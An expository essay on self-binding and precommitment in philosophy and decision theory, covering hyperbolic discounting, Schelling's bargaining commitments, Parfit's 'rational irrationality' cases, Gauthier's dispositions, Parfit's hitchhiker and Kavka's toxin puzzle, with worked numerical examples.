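# Whether an agent should reduce its own agency to stay committed to long-term goals, and what addiction shows about such commitments

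## Why an agent might want fewer choices later

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses has to sail past the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to a beach where they die. He wants to hear the song and still get home, so he plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders to add more rope if he begs to be released. He manages both only because the ropes stop him from going to the Sirens when he most wants to.

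Philosophers and economists use the story to ask whether an agent can serve its long-term goals better by being less free, or less inclined, to choose later. In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, Andreou argues that some benefits of cooperation and self-control go only to agents who can hold to an option they disprefer. At first sight, having fewer options should not help, because an agent can always ignore one it does not want. Andreou observes that commitment can also look redundant if the agent will still prefer the chosen option when the time comes, and irrational if it will not, since the agent must then take what it regards as the worse option.

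People limited their own future choices long before anyone explained why they would need to. For example, the economist Alfred Marshall noticed that the poor bought coal and alcohol in small amounts at retail prices, though keeping a larger stock at home would have cost them less. The psychiatrist George Ainslie recounts this in *"Eyes Open" Self Control* and credits the economist Robert Strotz with the first explanation. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) asked whether a person who chose the best spending plan for the years ahead would follow it if free to reconsider. He concluded that they generally would not, even if every expectation behind the plan came true.

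Thomas Schelling, an economist who had worked mostly on bargaining and arms control, took up the practical side. In his 1980 essay *The intimate contest for self-command*, he proposed that people manage themselves much as they manage others. A parent ties mittens on a child who scratches in its sleep, and an adult with hives can do the same to himself. The political theorist Jon Elster had already tried to define self-binding in the title essay of *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* (online 2009) to a later book, Elster usefully separated the reasons for binding oneself from the devices that do the binding, which are the easier part of the subject.

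### Agency, and how to have less of it

Agency here means having options, weighing them and acting on the result. Precommitment, or self-binding, is an act now that makes a later choice impossible, harder or less attractive, so that the agent carries out its present plan. *Rational Self-Commitment* (Verbeek 2007) reports Elster's original definition, which is narrower. Under that definition, the binding must remove at least one later option and add none, and it must be easier than doing the planned thing unbound. This includes tying oneself up with rope but excludes arranging a fine, which penalizes an option without removing it. Strotz had already counted both as precommitment, and that wider sense is more useful.

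An agent can reduce its own agency by removing some of its options, attaching penalties to others, handing control to someone else, or changing how it makes decisions.

The simplest way for an agent to limit its later choices is to remove options. Schelling mentions people who have their jaws wired shut, and a company dining room that took lunch orders by telephone at 9:30 and served only what had been ordered at noon. The diners had to choose soon after breakfast, when food tempted them least.

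A penalty leaves the option available but gives the agent a reason not to take it. Someone who tells her family that she has given up tobacco, for example, makes it more shameful to smoke again. But a penalty only works if the person weighs the consequences when the moment comes, whereas a physical restraint such as a rope works even if she doesn't.

Ulysses's rope would have been little use, though, if his crew had obeyed his later orders, so he also gave them the authority to ignore him. People do a milder version of this when they ask a friend to keep them to a calorie limit. The option still exists and the person can still consider it, but someone else decides whether they act on it.

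The last way is to adopt a less agentic decision procedure, one that follows a rule, plan or disposition without reconsidering it at the moment of action. Verbeek's Ulysses is an office worker who walks home past his favourite bar, the Sirens. He decides beforehand that if his friends call him over, he will wave and keep walking. He could still enter the bar without penalty, but he treats the question as settled. Verbeek calls this *rational* commitment, in contrast to the *causal* commitment of ropes and detours. The philosopher Derek Parfit describes a much more drastic case, in which a drug makes a robber's victim temporarily irrational and so unable to weigh options at all.

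### Two problems, often with one remedy

An agent can have two different reasons for limiting its later choices, which Elster (2003) distinguishes as strategic and non-strategic precommitment in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*.

In the strategic problem, other people act on their prediction that the agent will not follow through. A lender will not lend to a borrower they expect to default, but the borrower can get the money by signing an enforceable contract that makes default costly. The borrower may need this contract even if their preferences are sound and do not change.

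In Andreou's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two bank robbers each face two years in prison on a firearms charge, or twelve if the other supplies evidence of the robbery. The district attorney offers each a year off for supplying that evidence. Talking shortens each robber's sentence by a year whatever the other does, so both talk and serve eleven years, when they would have served two if both had kept quiet. Promising to stay silent does not help, because each can predict that the other will do better by breaking the promise. If both lost the option of talking, each would serve nine fewer years.

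The internal problem doesn't require another party. The agent knows that its own preferences will change and wants to prevent itself from acting on the later ones. Ulysses faced this problem with the Sirens, who were not bargaining with him.

An agent can foresee a change in its preferences without having this kind of problem. Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, gives the example of two travellers who each know they will want to watch the late film in their hotel room. One makes sure that her room has a television, as most people would. The other asks for a room without one, and might even pay extra for it. Only the second has a problem of what Schelling called self-command, because she wants to frustrate her later wish rather than provide for it.

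The same act can protect an agent from other people and from itself. Schelling remarks that leaving one's money at home for fear of thieves, or of friends who want loans, is not very different from leaving it there for fear of spending it. But a constraint aimed at other people works by changing what they do, so they have to know about it before they act. If they believe in it, they may never test it, so a convincing bluff might be enough. A constraint on oneself can be secret, but it has to hold when the temptation arrives. It is hard to see how a bluff could do that, since Schelling notes that deceit is common in dealing with others but nearly unavailable in dealing with oneself.

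### Preference reversal

Strotz explained why an agent's preferences might change even if it learns nothing new and its tastes stay the same. His explanation depends on how people discount the future, that is, how much less they value a reward because it comes later. He distinguished valuing a reward according to its calendar date from valuing it according to how far away it is, which economists had tended to treat as the same thing. A person may care specially about champagne on 26 September because it is her birthday, and the weight she gives it for that reason doesn't change as the date approaches. She may also care less about it because it is still months away, and since that weight grows as the months pass, only this kind of discounting can upset her plans.

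A simple formula shows how. Suppose that an agent values a reward of size *A* at a delay of *D* days as

*A* / (1 + *kD*),

where *k* measures impatience. Psychologists and economists call this hyperbolic discounting, after the shape of the curve. Let *k* be 1 per day, a figure that keeps the arithmetic easy and is not an estimate of anyone's impatience. The agent can have 60 on Tuesday or 100 on Wednesday. On Tuesday the 60 is worth its full 60, while the 100, a day off, is worth 100/2 = 50. The agent takes the 60. On Monday, however, the 60 was a day away and worth 60/2 = 30, and the 100 was two days away and worth 100/3, or 33.3. On Monday the agent preferred to wait.

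This is a preference reversal, a change of preference between two options caused only by one of them getting closer. If the rewards arrive at midnight as each day begins, the reversal in the example happens at noon on Monday, when the smaller reward is half a day away, the larger is a day and a half away, and both are worth 40.

Exponential discounting, the standard assumption in economics, produces no such reversal because it multiplies a reward's value by the same factor for every day of delay. With a factor of one half, an exponential agent makes the same choice on Tuesday as the hyperbolic agent, but it would have made that choice on any earlier day too.

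| Day of judging | 60 on Tuesday (hyperbolic) | 100 on Wednesday (hyperbolic) | 60 on Tuesday (exponential) | 100 on Wednesday (exponential) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | 20 | 25 | 15 | 12.5 |
| Monday | 30 | 33.3 | 30 | 25 |
| Tuesday | 60 | 50 | 60 | 50 |

However impatient an exponential agent is, it never reverses its earlier plans, because the delay cancels out when it compares the two rewards. If the daily factor is *d* and the smaller reward is *D* days away, the two values are 60*d*^*D* and 100*d*^(*D*+1). Their ratio is 60/(100*d*), which doesn't depend on *D*. The agent therefore prefers the 60 at every delay if *d* is below 0.6, and the 100 at every delay if *d* is above 0.6.

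Strotz proved the general result that, when the discount depends on distance in time, an agent that re-evaluates its plan will keep endorsing it only if it discounts all future dates at one constant rate. He explained that someone who decides in 1956 how to divide her spending between 1957 and 1958 will still agree with that division in 1957 only if the relative importance of the two years hasn't changed.

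The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) cites a series of experiments on people and other animals which suggest that real discount curves often cross. It gives the everyday example of someone who sincerely plans to save for retirement but, each time a chance to save comes up, prefers one more small indulgence first.

Schelling was less sure that discounting was the right description. He calculated that a person who furiously scratches his hives would need a discount rate of about 100 percent an hour, which compounds to an annual figure too large for his calculator. The hyperbolic formula partly answers this objection, because it is steep only at short delays. With *k* at 1 per day, a reward loses half its value over the first day of delay and only about 3 percent between the thirtieth day and the thirty-first. Someone frantic about the next hour can therefore still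 be sensible about next month. But nearness is probably not the full explanation even for Ulysses, since he has to be near the Sirens to hear them, but their song is what changes his desires.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Suppose that on Monday a woman with these hyperbolic preferences thinks about Tuesday's 60 and Wednesday's 100. What she does next depends on how she plans.

If she is *naive*, she plans to wait for the 100 and assumes that she will, but on Tuesday she takes the 60. She may well make the same plan for the next pair of rewards and drop it too. Strotz called such a person a "spendthrift".

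A *sophisticated* chooser adopts only plans that she predicts her later selves will carry out, which Strotz called consistent planning. On Monday she foresees that she will take the 60 on Tuesday, so she does not count on the 100. If she has no other options, she ends up with the same 60 as the naive chooser, but she isn't surprised. Foresight can even leave her with less. If someone offers an immediate 31 on Monday, the naive chooser turns it down because she expects to wait for the 100, which is worth 33.3 to her that day, and then she takes the 60 on Tuesday. The sophisticated chooser knows that she won't wait for the 100, so she compares the 31 with Tuesday's 60, which is worth only 30 to her on Monday, and takes the 31. *Commitment*, a chapter of Jason Collins's online text on behavioural economics, shows the same pattern with a viewer who settles for a mediocre film tonight because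 she knows she will never hold out for the great one in two weeks.

Foresight does give her a reason to bind herself. On Monday the 100 is worth 3.3 more to her than the 60, so she would pay up to 3.3 for any device that made her wait. She could have someone withdraw the 60, or she could arrange a fine for taking it. A fine above 10, payable at once, would make taking the 60 worth less to her on Tuesday than waiting, which is worth 50. If the fine isn't due until Wednesday, it has to exceed 20, because she discounts future penalties as well as future rewards. If the fine is large enough, she will wait and never have to pay it.

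Precommitment seems to require little sacrifice in theory, so Strotz sought to explain why people do not precommit more often. His explanation was that people are uncertain about what they will want and what opportunities will arise, which leads them to make sacrifices to keep their options open as well.

The *resolute* chooser needs no commitment device. On Tuesday, 60 now looks better to her than 100 tomorrow, as it does to the others, but she waits because that was her plan. She gets the 100 without paying anyone. Andreou points out that if agents can choose this way, ropes and fines may be a needlessly roundabout way to get what a resolution would achieve without them.

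Theorists disagree about whether a rational agent *can* choose like this. Strotz thought it irrational to keep following a plan that is no longer the best just because it once was. According to Verbeek, Elster went further, taking a preference to be simply what a person chooses when she has the choice. On that view, no one can choose against her own preference, so the only possible commitments are causal ones.

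Verbeek replies that preferences are comparative judgements of value, and a person can judge one thing better at the moment and still do another. The resolution has to leave her free to fail, or it would constrain her just as being tied up would. He rejects the philosopher Scott Shapiro's view that a genuine decision removes the other option, because deciding would then always cure weakness of will, and it plainly does not. Verbeek thinks the resolution is rational because the agent has grounds to distrust the judgement she will make at the last minute. Where she has no such grounds, he thinks she should not bind herself. For example, an eleven-year-old boy who finds girls "yucky", but has noticed that older boys come to like them, would be foolish to swear off their company for life.

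It is unclear which side of that line the 60 and the 100 fall on. On Tuesday the woman still knows everything she knew on Monday. If she misjudges a reward because it is near, she has the grounds that Verbeek asks for, and her Monday plan should take priority. But if a person may reasonably care about getting something sooner, then on Tuesday she has simply come to want something else, as the boy will.

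## The robber, the hostages and the drug

The woman choosing between 60 and 100 only has to worry about her own later preferences. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes a man whose preferences do not change, and who is in danger because someone else can rely on them.

A robber breaks into a man's house and hears him phoning the police, who need at least fifteen minutes to arrive because the nearest town is far away. The robber orders the man to open the safe where he keeps his gold. He says he will start shooting the man's children, one by one, unless he has the gold in five minutes.

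The father's two obvious choices are both bad. If he opens the safe, the robber will have the gold but may well kill the whole family before driving away, so that they can't tell the police the make and number of his car. If the father refuses, the robber will probably shoot one child to show that he means what he says. Parfit thinks the whole family will very likely die either way.

The father has read Schelling, and he has a drug that makes a person very irrational for a short time. He drinks a mouthful before the robber can stop him. Within seconds he is reeling about the room, saying that because he loves his children, the robber should kill them. When the robber tortures him, he says it is agony and asks for more.

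The threat was only ever a means of getting the safe open. It relied on the father understanding what would happen to his children, wanting to prevent it, and opening the safe for that reason. Now that he no longer acts on such reasons, shooting a child would add a murder to the robber's crimes and leave the safe shut. The robber's best option is to run. Parfit adds that he has less reason to kill the father as a witness, since a man in that state is unlikely to write down a number plate. (The children still might, so the drug removes only part of that motive.)

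The father might hurt himself or his children before the police come, but because he has no gun, Parfit considers this risk small next to the risk that the robber will kill them all. Parfit concludes that on any plausible theory of rationality the father should take the drug, even though it will make him act very irrationally. He calls this "rational irrationality". He first named this hostage-and-pill case Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery and later shortened the name to Schelling's Case.

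Some readers doubted the story when the philosopher Richard Chappell retold it in his blog post *Rational Irrationality* (2005). One commented that the robber loses nothing by shooting a child anyway, and that a madman might open the safe for no reason. Chappell replied that the details of such thought experiments matter little once the general idea is clear. That is a fair defence of Parfit, who needs only one possible case, but anyone who wants to apply the idea elsewhere has to know which details make the drug work.

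### Schelling on losing control

The book that the father remembers, *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960), was already well known for its advice on giving up control. Schelling argued that it can be rational to wish to be less than fully rational. He noted that a person might escape extortion by "drugging his brain", moving somewhere conspicuously out of reach, having his assets legally impounded, or breaking the hand he uses to sign cheques. The extortionist then cannot get paid, however much he frightens his victim.

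Schelling could put a drug and a broken hand on the same list because he thought of rationality as a collection of separate abilities. Some of them depend on things outside the person's head, such as a working hearing aid or a reliable postal service. An agent can give up one of these abilities and keep the rest. Schelling mentions an old English law that made it a serious crime to pay off pirates along the coast. He also mentions the secret ballot, which makes a voter hard to intimidate because he has no way to prove how he voted.

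Schelling's general claim was that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a short recollection from 1993, he traced the idea to graduate school, when he was reading reviews of a book on game theory. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing people use it.

In one of his examples, a buyer wants a house for $16,000 but would pay up to $20,000. The seller knows this, so it is useless for the buyer to say that he won't go above $16,000. But he could make an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than that. Buying at $16,000 would still leave him $4,000 ahead. At $17,000 he would gain $3,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, so he would do better to walk away. Once the seller has seen the contract, she can take $16,000 or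 lose the sale.

The buyer's bet works because he stays rational and responds to incentives, whereas the father's drug works because he stops responding to them. A safe that nobody could open before morning would have protected the gold just as well and left the father sane. But he would then have remained a good witness, and the robber would still have had that reason to kill him.

### What the drug has to do

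The plan works only if the robber knows that the father has really taken the drug. If he thinks the father is acting, he may shoot a child to find out, and the father can no longer save the next one by paying. The father is then worse off than if he had not taken the drug. Schelling similarly warned bargainers that a commitment needlessly reduces their flexibility unless the other side can see and understand it. Acting would be better for the father if he could do it convincingly, since he would stay rational. Parfit agrees in a later paper on the case, but stipulates that this robber would know the difference, perhaps because the drug gives people a characteristic look in the eyes.

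The drug also fails if the robber can reverse it. He can't frighten a drugged man into swallowing an antidote, but he could pour it down the man's throat. If the effect lasted only three minutes, he could wait, since the police are at least ten minutes away. If somebody else in the house knew the combination, he could threaten that person instead. Schelling found this last weakness in the house buyer's bet. The seller can offer the third person a small sum to cancel it, and that person should accept, since he gets nothing if the house sells for $16,000. The bet moves the bargaining to the third person, so it helps only if he is hard to reach.

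The father's strategy also depends on timing. The robber has set a deadline of five minutes, and the drug takes effect within seconds. If it took ten minutes, the father would still be sane at the deadline, and a robber who had watched him drink would have every reason to hurry. The robber could also have committed himself first by announcing at the door that he would shoot a child if anyone reached for a bottle. The father would have had to consider that threat while sane. Schelling saw that when two bargainers can both bind themselves absolutely, the first to do so wins. If they bargain by letter and their commitments cross in the post, neither can back down from their incompatible positions and the sale fails.

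Finally, the drug has to wear off. Parfit remarks in a note to the later paper that if the father had to choose a disposition for the rest of his life, he should stay sane and hand over the gold, even though Parfit thinks handing it over carries a great risk of death. The drug must therefore last longer than the robber can risk staying, about a quarter of an hour, but not much longer. This is difficult to arrange, because whatever makes the state hard to reverse during the robbery could also make it hard to reverse afterwards.

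The kind of irrationality the drug produces also matters. Schelling pointed out that people can be irrational in many ways, such as having inconsistent values, calculating badly or being unable to take in messages. The father needs to become indifferent to threats without becoming likely to open the safe at random or attack his children. The robber has to stay rational, because the drug doesn't protect the family if he shoots people out of spite when he doesn't get his way.

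### Parfit and Gauthier on the acts that follow

Parfit's main opponent on the case, the philosopher David Gauthier, agreed that the father should take the drug. In Parfit's later telling, the drugged father beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Parfit thought these acts were irrational, but Gauthier thought they were rational because it was in the father's interest to be in the state that led to them.

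Gauthier's larger purpose was to show that self-interested people have reason to be moral. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* outlines the argument of Gauthier's book *Morals by Agreement*, which relies on dispositions, or standing tendencies to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation. Gauthier argues that it is rational for an agent to acquire a disposition to behave morally towards people who have the same disposition, because it brings her the highest utility she can get in dealing with them, and that once she has it, it is rational to act on it. If she is disposed to break her promises whenever she would gain by it, others will leave her out of agreements that would have benefited her. She would do even better by only *seeming* trustworthy than by being so, but Gauthier thought that people are too easy to see through for that to work reliably.

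On the standard self-interest theory, an act is rational if it has the best expected results for the agent. Gauthier applies that test to dispositions instead, and counts an act as rational if it comes from a rational disposition. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit gives this argument its best chance by imagining agents who are completely transparent, meaning that others can reliably detect their dispositions. He accepts that it can be rational to acquire a disposition, but denies that acting on it must then be rational too.

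His test case, Your Fatal Threat, involves two transparent people on a desert island. One has a bomb and makes himself a threat-fulfiller, someone who always carries out his threats, even when doing so is very bad for him. He forces the other to work for him by repeatedly threatening to blow up the island. The captive then makes himself a threat-ignorer, someone who always ignores threats, however bad the result. The captor can see the change and knows that another threat would only oblige him to kill them both, so the captive is free. But one day the captor forgets that the captive has changed. He demands the captive's coconut and threatens to set off the bomb. The captive ignores the threat, so the captor sets off the bomb and they both die.

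Was it rational to refuse the coconut? Parfit goes through three principles that Gauthier might use to answer.

Gauthier started from principle (A), under which it is rational to act on a disposition if the agent acquired it in the reasonable belief that it would make his life go better. The captive reasonably believed this about his disposition, so under (A) it is rational for him to refuse the coconut and die. Gauthier at first accepted this conclusion.

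He later moved to principle (B), under which the agent must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made his life go better. When the captor makes his fatal demand, the captive learns that it did not, so he no longer has to act on it. Parfit then changes the story so that the captive would have died some time ago if he had not become a threat-ignorer, perhaps because he would have obeyed some fatal order. The captive has now gained more life from the disposition than he is about to lose by it, so (B) again makes it rational to refuse. To rule out the reply that death is better than slavery, Parfit adds that a rescue party has just landed on the beach, so the captive could give up one coconut and soon be free. Parfit sees no reason why the captive should die by acting on a disposition just because it once saved him.

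According to principle (C), acting on a disposition is rational if the agent has reason to believe that *having* it is making his life go better now. This gives what Parfit considers the right answer about the coconut. It also fits what Gauthier wrote about the drugged father, whose madness is useful for as long as the robber is in the house. But (C) does not help to defend keeping promises. Being trustworthy benefits a person while she negotiates an agreement, but it may be a burden when she has to keep her word. If she could break a promise quickly and in secret, she would do better to lose her trustworthiness for just that long, and (C) would then make breaking the promise rational.

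| Principle | Refusing the coconut | Refusing it after the disposition once saved his life | A promise one could safely break | The drugged father burning his manuscripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A) Reasonable belief when acquiring it | Rational | Rational | Rational to keep | Rational |
| (B) Acquiring it has paid overall | Not supported | Rational | Rational to keep | Rational |
| (C) Having it pays now | Not supported | Not supported | Rational to break | Rational |

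The last column is the most awkward for Gauthier, because all three principles approve of burning the manuscripts. He replied that the father's crazy behaviour is useful because it convinces the robber, and that on any view useful acts can be rational. Parfit answered by changing the case so that the robber sees the father drink the drug and already knows what it does. The father then has nothing to prove, and burning the manuscripts only destroys them. On Gauthier's view the act is still rational, because it results from an advantageous state. Parfit finds that very hard to believe, and it is difficult to disagree with him while using "rational" in its ordinary sense.

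Parfit also considers whether Gauthier could say that the agent has no choice. If the captive cannot bring himself to give up the coconut, perhaps it makes no sense to say that he should. Parfit replies that a person could have acted otherwise, in the sense that matters here, if nothing but his own desires and dispositions stopped him. The strength of a disposition may excuse him from some criticism, but it doesn't make the act sensible.

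Gauthier also used the example of nuclear deterrence. Forming an intention to retaliate may protect a country from attack. If that makes it rational to form the intention, he argued, it must be rational to carry it out when deterrence fails, because nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the actions it requires. The philosopher David Lewis agreed that the intention could be rational but denied that the retaliation would be. Parfit sides with Lewis, saying that the intention protects the country and the retaliation would only be an unwelcome side effect of it. Gauthier later gave up the claim that it is rational to carry out a threat that has failed, but he continued to defend keeping assurances.

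Parfit's separation of the disposition from its side effects works well for the father, because the robber would leave whether or not the manuscripts burned. It fits the island case less well. If the captive would give up the coconut when threatened, he isn't a threat-ignorer, and a captor who could see him perfectly would know it, so he can't have the protection and keep the option of yielding. Functional decision theory and related proposals build on this connection between what an agent would do and what others predict. Parfit can accept the connection and still hold that refusing is terrible for the captive. His view implies that an agent may have good reason to put himself in a position where he will act badly.

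### Joe, Tom and the pill

Chappell's *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, a later post on the discussion site LessWrong, gives the island story a more domestic setting. Tom, the transparent threat-fulfiller, wears a bomb and tells his neighbour Joe that he will kill them both if Joe doesn't shine his shoes. Joe shines them, then takes a pill that makes him transparently disposed to ignore threats. The next day Tom leaves him alone. Then Tom has a mental glitch and threatens Joe again. Joe ignores the threat and the bomb goes off.

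Chappell was arguing against a view common on the site, that it is rational to act on any disposition one would wish to have. He agrees with Parfit that taking the pill was a good idea but that ignoring the last threat was disastrous.

One commenter, using standard game theory, replied that Joe wants Tom to *believe* he will ignore threats, and doesn't really want to be irrational. Once Tom believes this and stops making threats, each man's strategy is a best response to the other's, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The commenter is right about the ordinary days, when ignoring threats does Joe no harm because Tom doesn't make any. On the day of the glitch, however, Tom has made a threat and will carry it out, so Joe's best response is to shine the shoes.

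Another commenter thought Joe should judge the pill by how often Tom makes this kind of mistake. The pill deters Tom when he is thinking clearly, but leaves Joe badly exposed when Tom isn't. So Joe has to compare how many threats the pill will prevent with how many will come anyway, and consider how much harm each would do him.

Suppose that Joe loses 1 each time he yields to a threat and 100 each time he ignores one, and that without the pill he would face 30 threats a year and yield to them all. He then loses 30 a year without the pill. With it, he loses 100 for each threat made by mistake, so he is better off taking it if he expects fewer than 0.3 such threats a year, or about one every three years and four months. If Tom threatens him by mistake once in ten years, Joe loses an average of 10 a year with the pill, which is 20 less than without it. If Tom does so once a year, Joe loses 100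 a year and would be much better off without the pill, even though he would have to go on shining shoes.

In general, if yielding costs *c*, Joe expects *n* threats a year without the pill, and an ignored threat costs *L*, the pill pays when the expected number of mistaken threats is below

*nc* / *L*.

To meet this threshold, the pill has to stop more than 99 percent of the 30 threats. A loss of 100 is also low for an explosion that kills Joe. If he puts the loss at 10,000, the threshold drops to 0.003 mistaken threats a year, or one in about 333 years, and the pill has to stop more than 99.99 percent of them. A pill of this kind therefore suits someone who faces frequent demands, but only if the opponents are calculating rather than erratic and an occasional failure is survivable.

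The pill could include an exception, so that Joe ignores threats unless he can see that Tom has slipped and is about to kill them both. Gauthier considered this kind of amendment to the captive's disposition and thought that it might reduce the disposition's value. The same arithmetic shows why. With 0.2 mistaken threats a year, Joe loses 20 a year under the plain pill. With the exception, he loses only 1 per mistaken threat, but Tom can now profit by pretending to slip, and Joe also loses 1 each time the pretence works. The exception is worth having only if Tom gets away with fewer than 19.8 pretended slips a year. If Tom is good at pretending, he can make all 30 of his old threats this way, leaving Joe no better off than he was without the pill.

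Joe can use these sums to decide whether to take the pill, but they don't settle whether Parfit or Gauthier is right. When Tom is at the door with the bomb, yielding still means a loss of 1 and ignoring him still means a loss of 100, however good the pill looked when Joe took it.

### What the case proves, and what it takes for granted

Parfit used the robbery to refute a principle he calls (G1). According to (G1), if it is rational to give oneself a motive, and would be irrational to get rid of it, then it can't be irrational to act on it. The father meets both conditions for as long as the robber is in the house, yet his acts are plainly irrational, so (G1) is false. Even a contrived counterexample is enough to refute it. The case also answers the objection that the self-interest theory can recommend becoming the kind of person who acts against it. Parfit thinks any acceptable theory will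 sometimes do that.

The same pattern occurs without robbers or drugs. Parfit describes a writer, Kate, who believes that only the quality of her own experience matters to her interests. But her strongest desire is for her books to be as good as possible, and she often works until she is exhausted and depressed. By her own standards, working this much is irrational. Yet she would work less only if she cared much less about the books, and then her work would bore her and her life would go worse overall. She therefore has good reason to keep a desire that regularly makes her do what is worse for her.

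Kate already had her desire and the father had his drug, so their cases don't show that a person can reduce her own agency by resolution alone. Gauthier suggested that a person who thought retaliation irrational would be unable to form the intention to retaliate. Parfit doubts that this is always true and cites the drug as a counterexample, but he accepts that such dispositions may often be hard to acquire for someone who thinks it irrational to act on them. That person might first have to change her beliefs about what is rational, and it is hard to adopt a belief merely because it would be useful. Parfit imagines paying hypnotists to change her beliefs. They would also have to make her forget the visit, because she could not keep the new belief if she remembered how she got it.

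Gauthier would say that no hypnotist is needed, because his view is correct and people can simply come to accept it. His argument originally began from the standard self-interest theory. People would be better off believing his theory instead, so the standard theory implies that they should, and he concluded that his theory was true. The philosopher Shelly Kagan suggested the flaw to Parfit. If the standard theory is true, Gauthier's is false, because the two conflict, and if the standard theory is false, what it implies people should believe gives no support to his. Gauthier later argued for his view directly, but Parfit thinks that he still relied on the benefits of believing it, which are no evidence that it is true. A demon might reward people for believing that no act is rational unless the agent is called Bertie and is wearing a pink bow tie. People would then benefit from believing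 something false.

The case also depends on there being somebody to deter. The drug helps the father only because the robber sees its effect, realizes that threats are now useless, and leaves. A craving can't be deterred in this way, so a person who wants to protect a plan from his own appetites can't assume that the same remedy will help him.

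## Adopting a decision procedure that does not reconsider

The father needed a drug to stop him responding to threats. An agent that could change how it makes decisions might get the same protection and stay sane. Several philosophers and decision theorists think an agent should make such a change whenever other people's help depends on something that it will later regret having to do. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

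1. An agent that works out the best action afresh at every step will drop any plan whose last step costs it something and gains it nothing more.
2. People who foresee this will withhold whatever they would have given in return for the last step.
3. An agent that completes its plans without re-optimising gets those benefits, which are worth more than the last steps cost.
4. The agent can adopt such a procedure, and other people can tell whether it has.
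5. Therefore the agent should adopt the procedure, by the same standard of self-interest that it now applies at every step.

The conclusion applies only to adopting the procedure. It doesn't imply that the last step, which leaves the agent worse off, is rational when the time comes. Parfit and Gauthier disagreed on this point.

### A rescue in the desert

The standard example comes from the same book as the robbery. Parfit imagines that his car has broken down in a desert at midnight and the only other driver nearby is a stranger. He offers her a large reward to take him home, where he can pay her. But he can't lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. Once he is home, he will no longer need her help, and paying her will only make him worse off. If he would refuse to pay for that reason, he can't honestly promise the reward, and the stranger will leave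 him there.

*Rationality and Success* (Greene, 2013) spells out the stipulations the story needs. The hitchhiker cares only about getting home and keeping his money, he has no device that would force him to pay, and the driver can't penalize him for refusing. If he could sign an enforceable contract, he would sign it, as a borrower does.

Suppose that the rescue is worth *V* to him, the payment costs *c*, and the driver predicts correctly with probability *p*. If he is disposed to pay, he gets the lift with probability *p* and then pays, so he can expect *p*(*V* − *c*). If he is disposed not to pay, he gets the lift only when the driver misjudges him, so he can expect (1 − *p*)*V*. Being disposed to pay is better when

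*p* > *V* / (2*V* − *c*).

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, set the payment at $1,000 and treat death as a loss of $1,000,000. The threshold for the driver's accuracy is then about 0.50025, slightly better than a coin toss. Their driver is right 99 percent of the time, so the payer can expect $989,010 and the non-payer $10,000. A higher price requires a more accurate driver, who must be right two thirds of the time at $500,000 and about 91 percent of the time at $900,000.

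The formula assumes that the driver is equally good at recognizing payers and non-payers. A trusting driver who picks up 99 percent of both gives nobody a reason to be honest, because a non-payer ends up $990 ahead on average. The disposition to pay is worth having only if the driver is more than *V*/(*V* − *c*) times as likely to rescue a payer as a non-payer, which is about 1.001 times here.

Parfit's hitchhiker reveals his beliefs, and Gauthier's agents reveal their dispositions. Greene argues that what really matters is a reliable prediction of what the agent will do, and that his present state of mind is only evidence for it. If the driver can see that the hitchhiker sincerely intends to pay but expects him to change his mind in town, she will leave him behind. This makes the fourth premise more demanding, since the new procedure has to last until payment is due.

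Greene thinks such situations are common, because people make these predictions when they grant parole, tenure or a security clearance, or decide whom to marry. An agent can also make such a prediction about himself. Greene describes a runner who gets himself out of the house by agreeing with himself to run three laps of the park today instead of four. If he expects to decide after the third lap to run the fourth, the deal no longer tempts him, and he runs none.

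### Kavka's toxin

Unlike the driver, who wants her money, the billionaire in a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka doesn't care whether the agent acts at all. The billionaire will pay $1 million to someone who, at midnight tonight, intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin causes a day of severe pain but no lasting harm. *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* (Levy 2009) discusses a version in which a brain scanner checks for the intention at midnight and the money arrives in the morning, after which the winner can pour the toxin away.

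Kavka argued that a clear-headed person can't win the million dollars. By the afternoon she will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin won't change that. She knows tonight that she will have no good reason to drink it and a strong reason not to. If people can't intend to do what they believe they will have no good reason to do, she can't form the intention to drink.

Kavka's argument gives a reason to doubt the fourth premise, that the agent can adopt the procedure at all. Gauthier replied that drinking the toxin *is* rational, so a reasonable person can intend to do it. He compared whole courses of action. Someone who intends to drink and does so gets a million dollars and a day of pain, which is better than getting neither. Intending to drink and then changing one's mind would be better still, but Gauthier denied that anyone can adopt this course, because a person who plans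 to change her mind doesn't intend to drink.

Levy accepts that intending to drink would be rational, since forming the intention earns the money, but he denies that this makes drinking rational. Gauthier calls the course of intending to drink and then drinking rational because its outcome is better than the alternative's. Levy applies the same test to the act alone and finds drinking worse, because it adds a day of pain. To answer him, Gauthier would have to show that an act is rational because it belongs to a rational course, whatever the act's own results. Levy finds no argument for this in Gauthier's work and, like Parfit, doesn't accept the usefulness of believing it as an argument.

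He also considers whether the intention might count as a promise to oneself. He replies that such a promise, made only to get rich, creates at most a practical duty to look after one's own interests, and by the afternoon drinking would go against those interests.

Andreou suggests a possible reply, which is that verdicts on procedures and acts seem to conflict only when people judge one as a whole and the other moment by moment. She may be right, but the woman with the glass would still not know which way to judge both. Levy's verdict seems more natural, because the woman already has the money and the only thing left to settle is whether she will be in pain.

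Greene argues that the puzzle doesn't count against agents who re-optimise. Such an agent would gladly acquire the intention before midnight if she could, and discard it afterwards. Nobody could do better, and her decision about drinking never costs her the money. It would if the billionaire instead paid for a reliable prediction that she would drink. The argument for giving up re-optimisation is therefore much stronger when others respond to what the agent will do than when they reward a passing state of mind.

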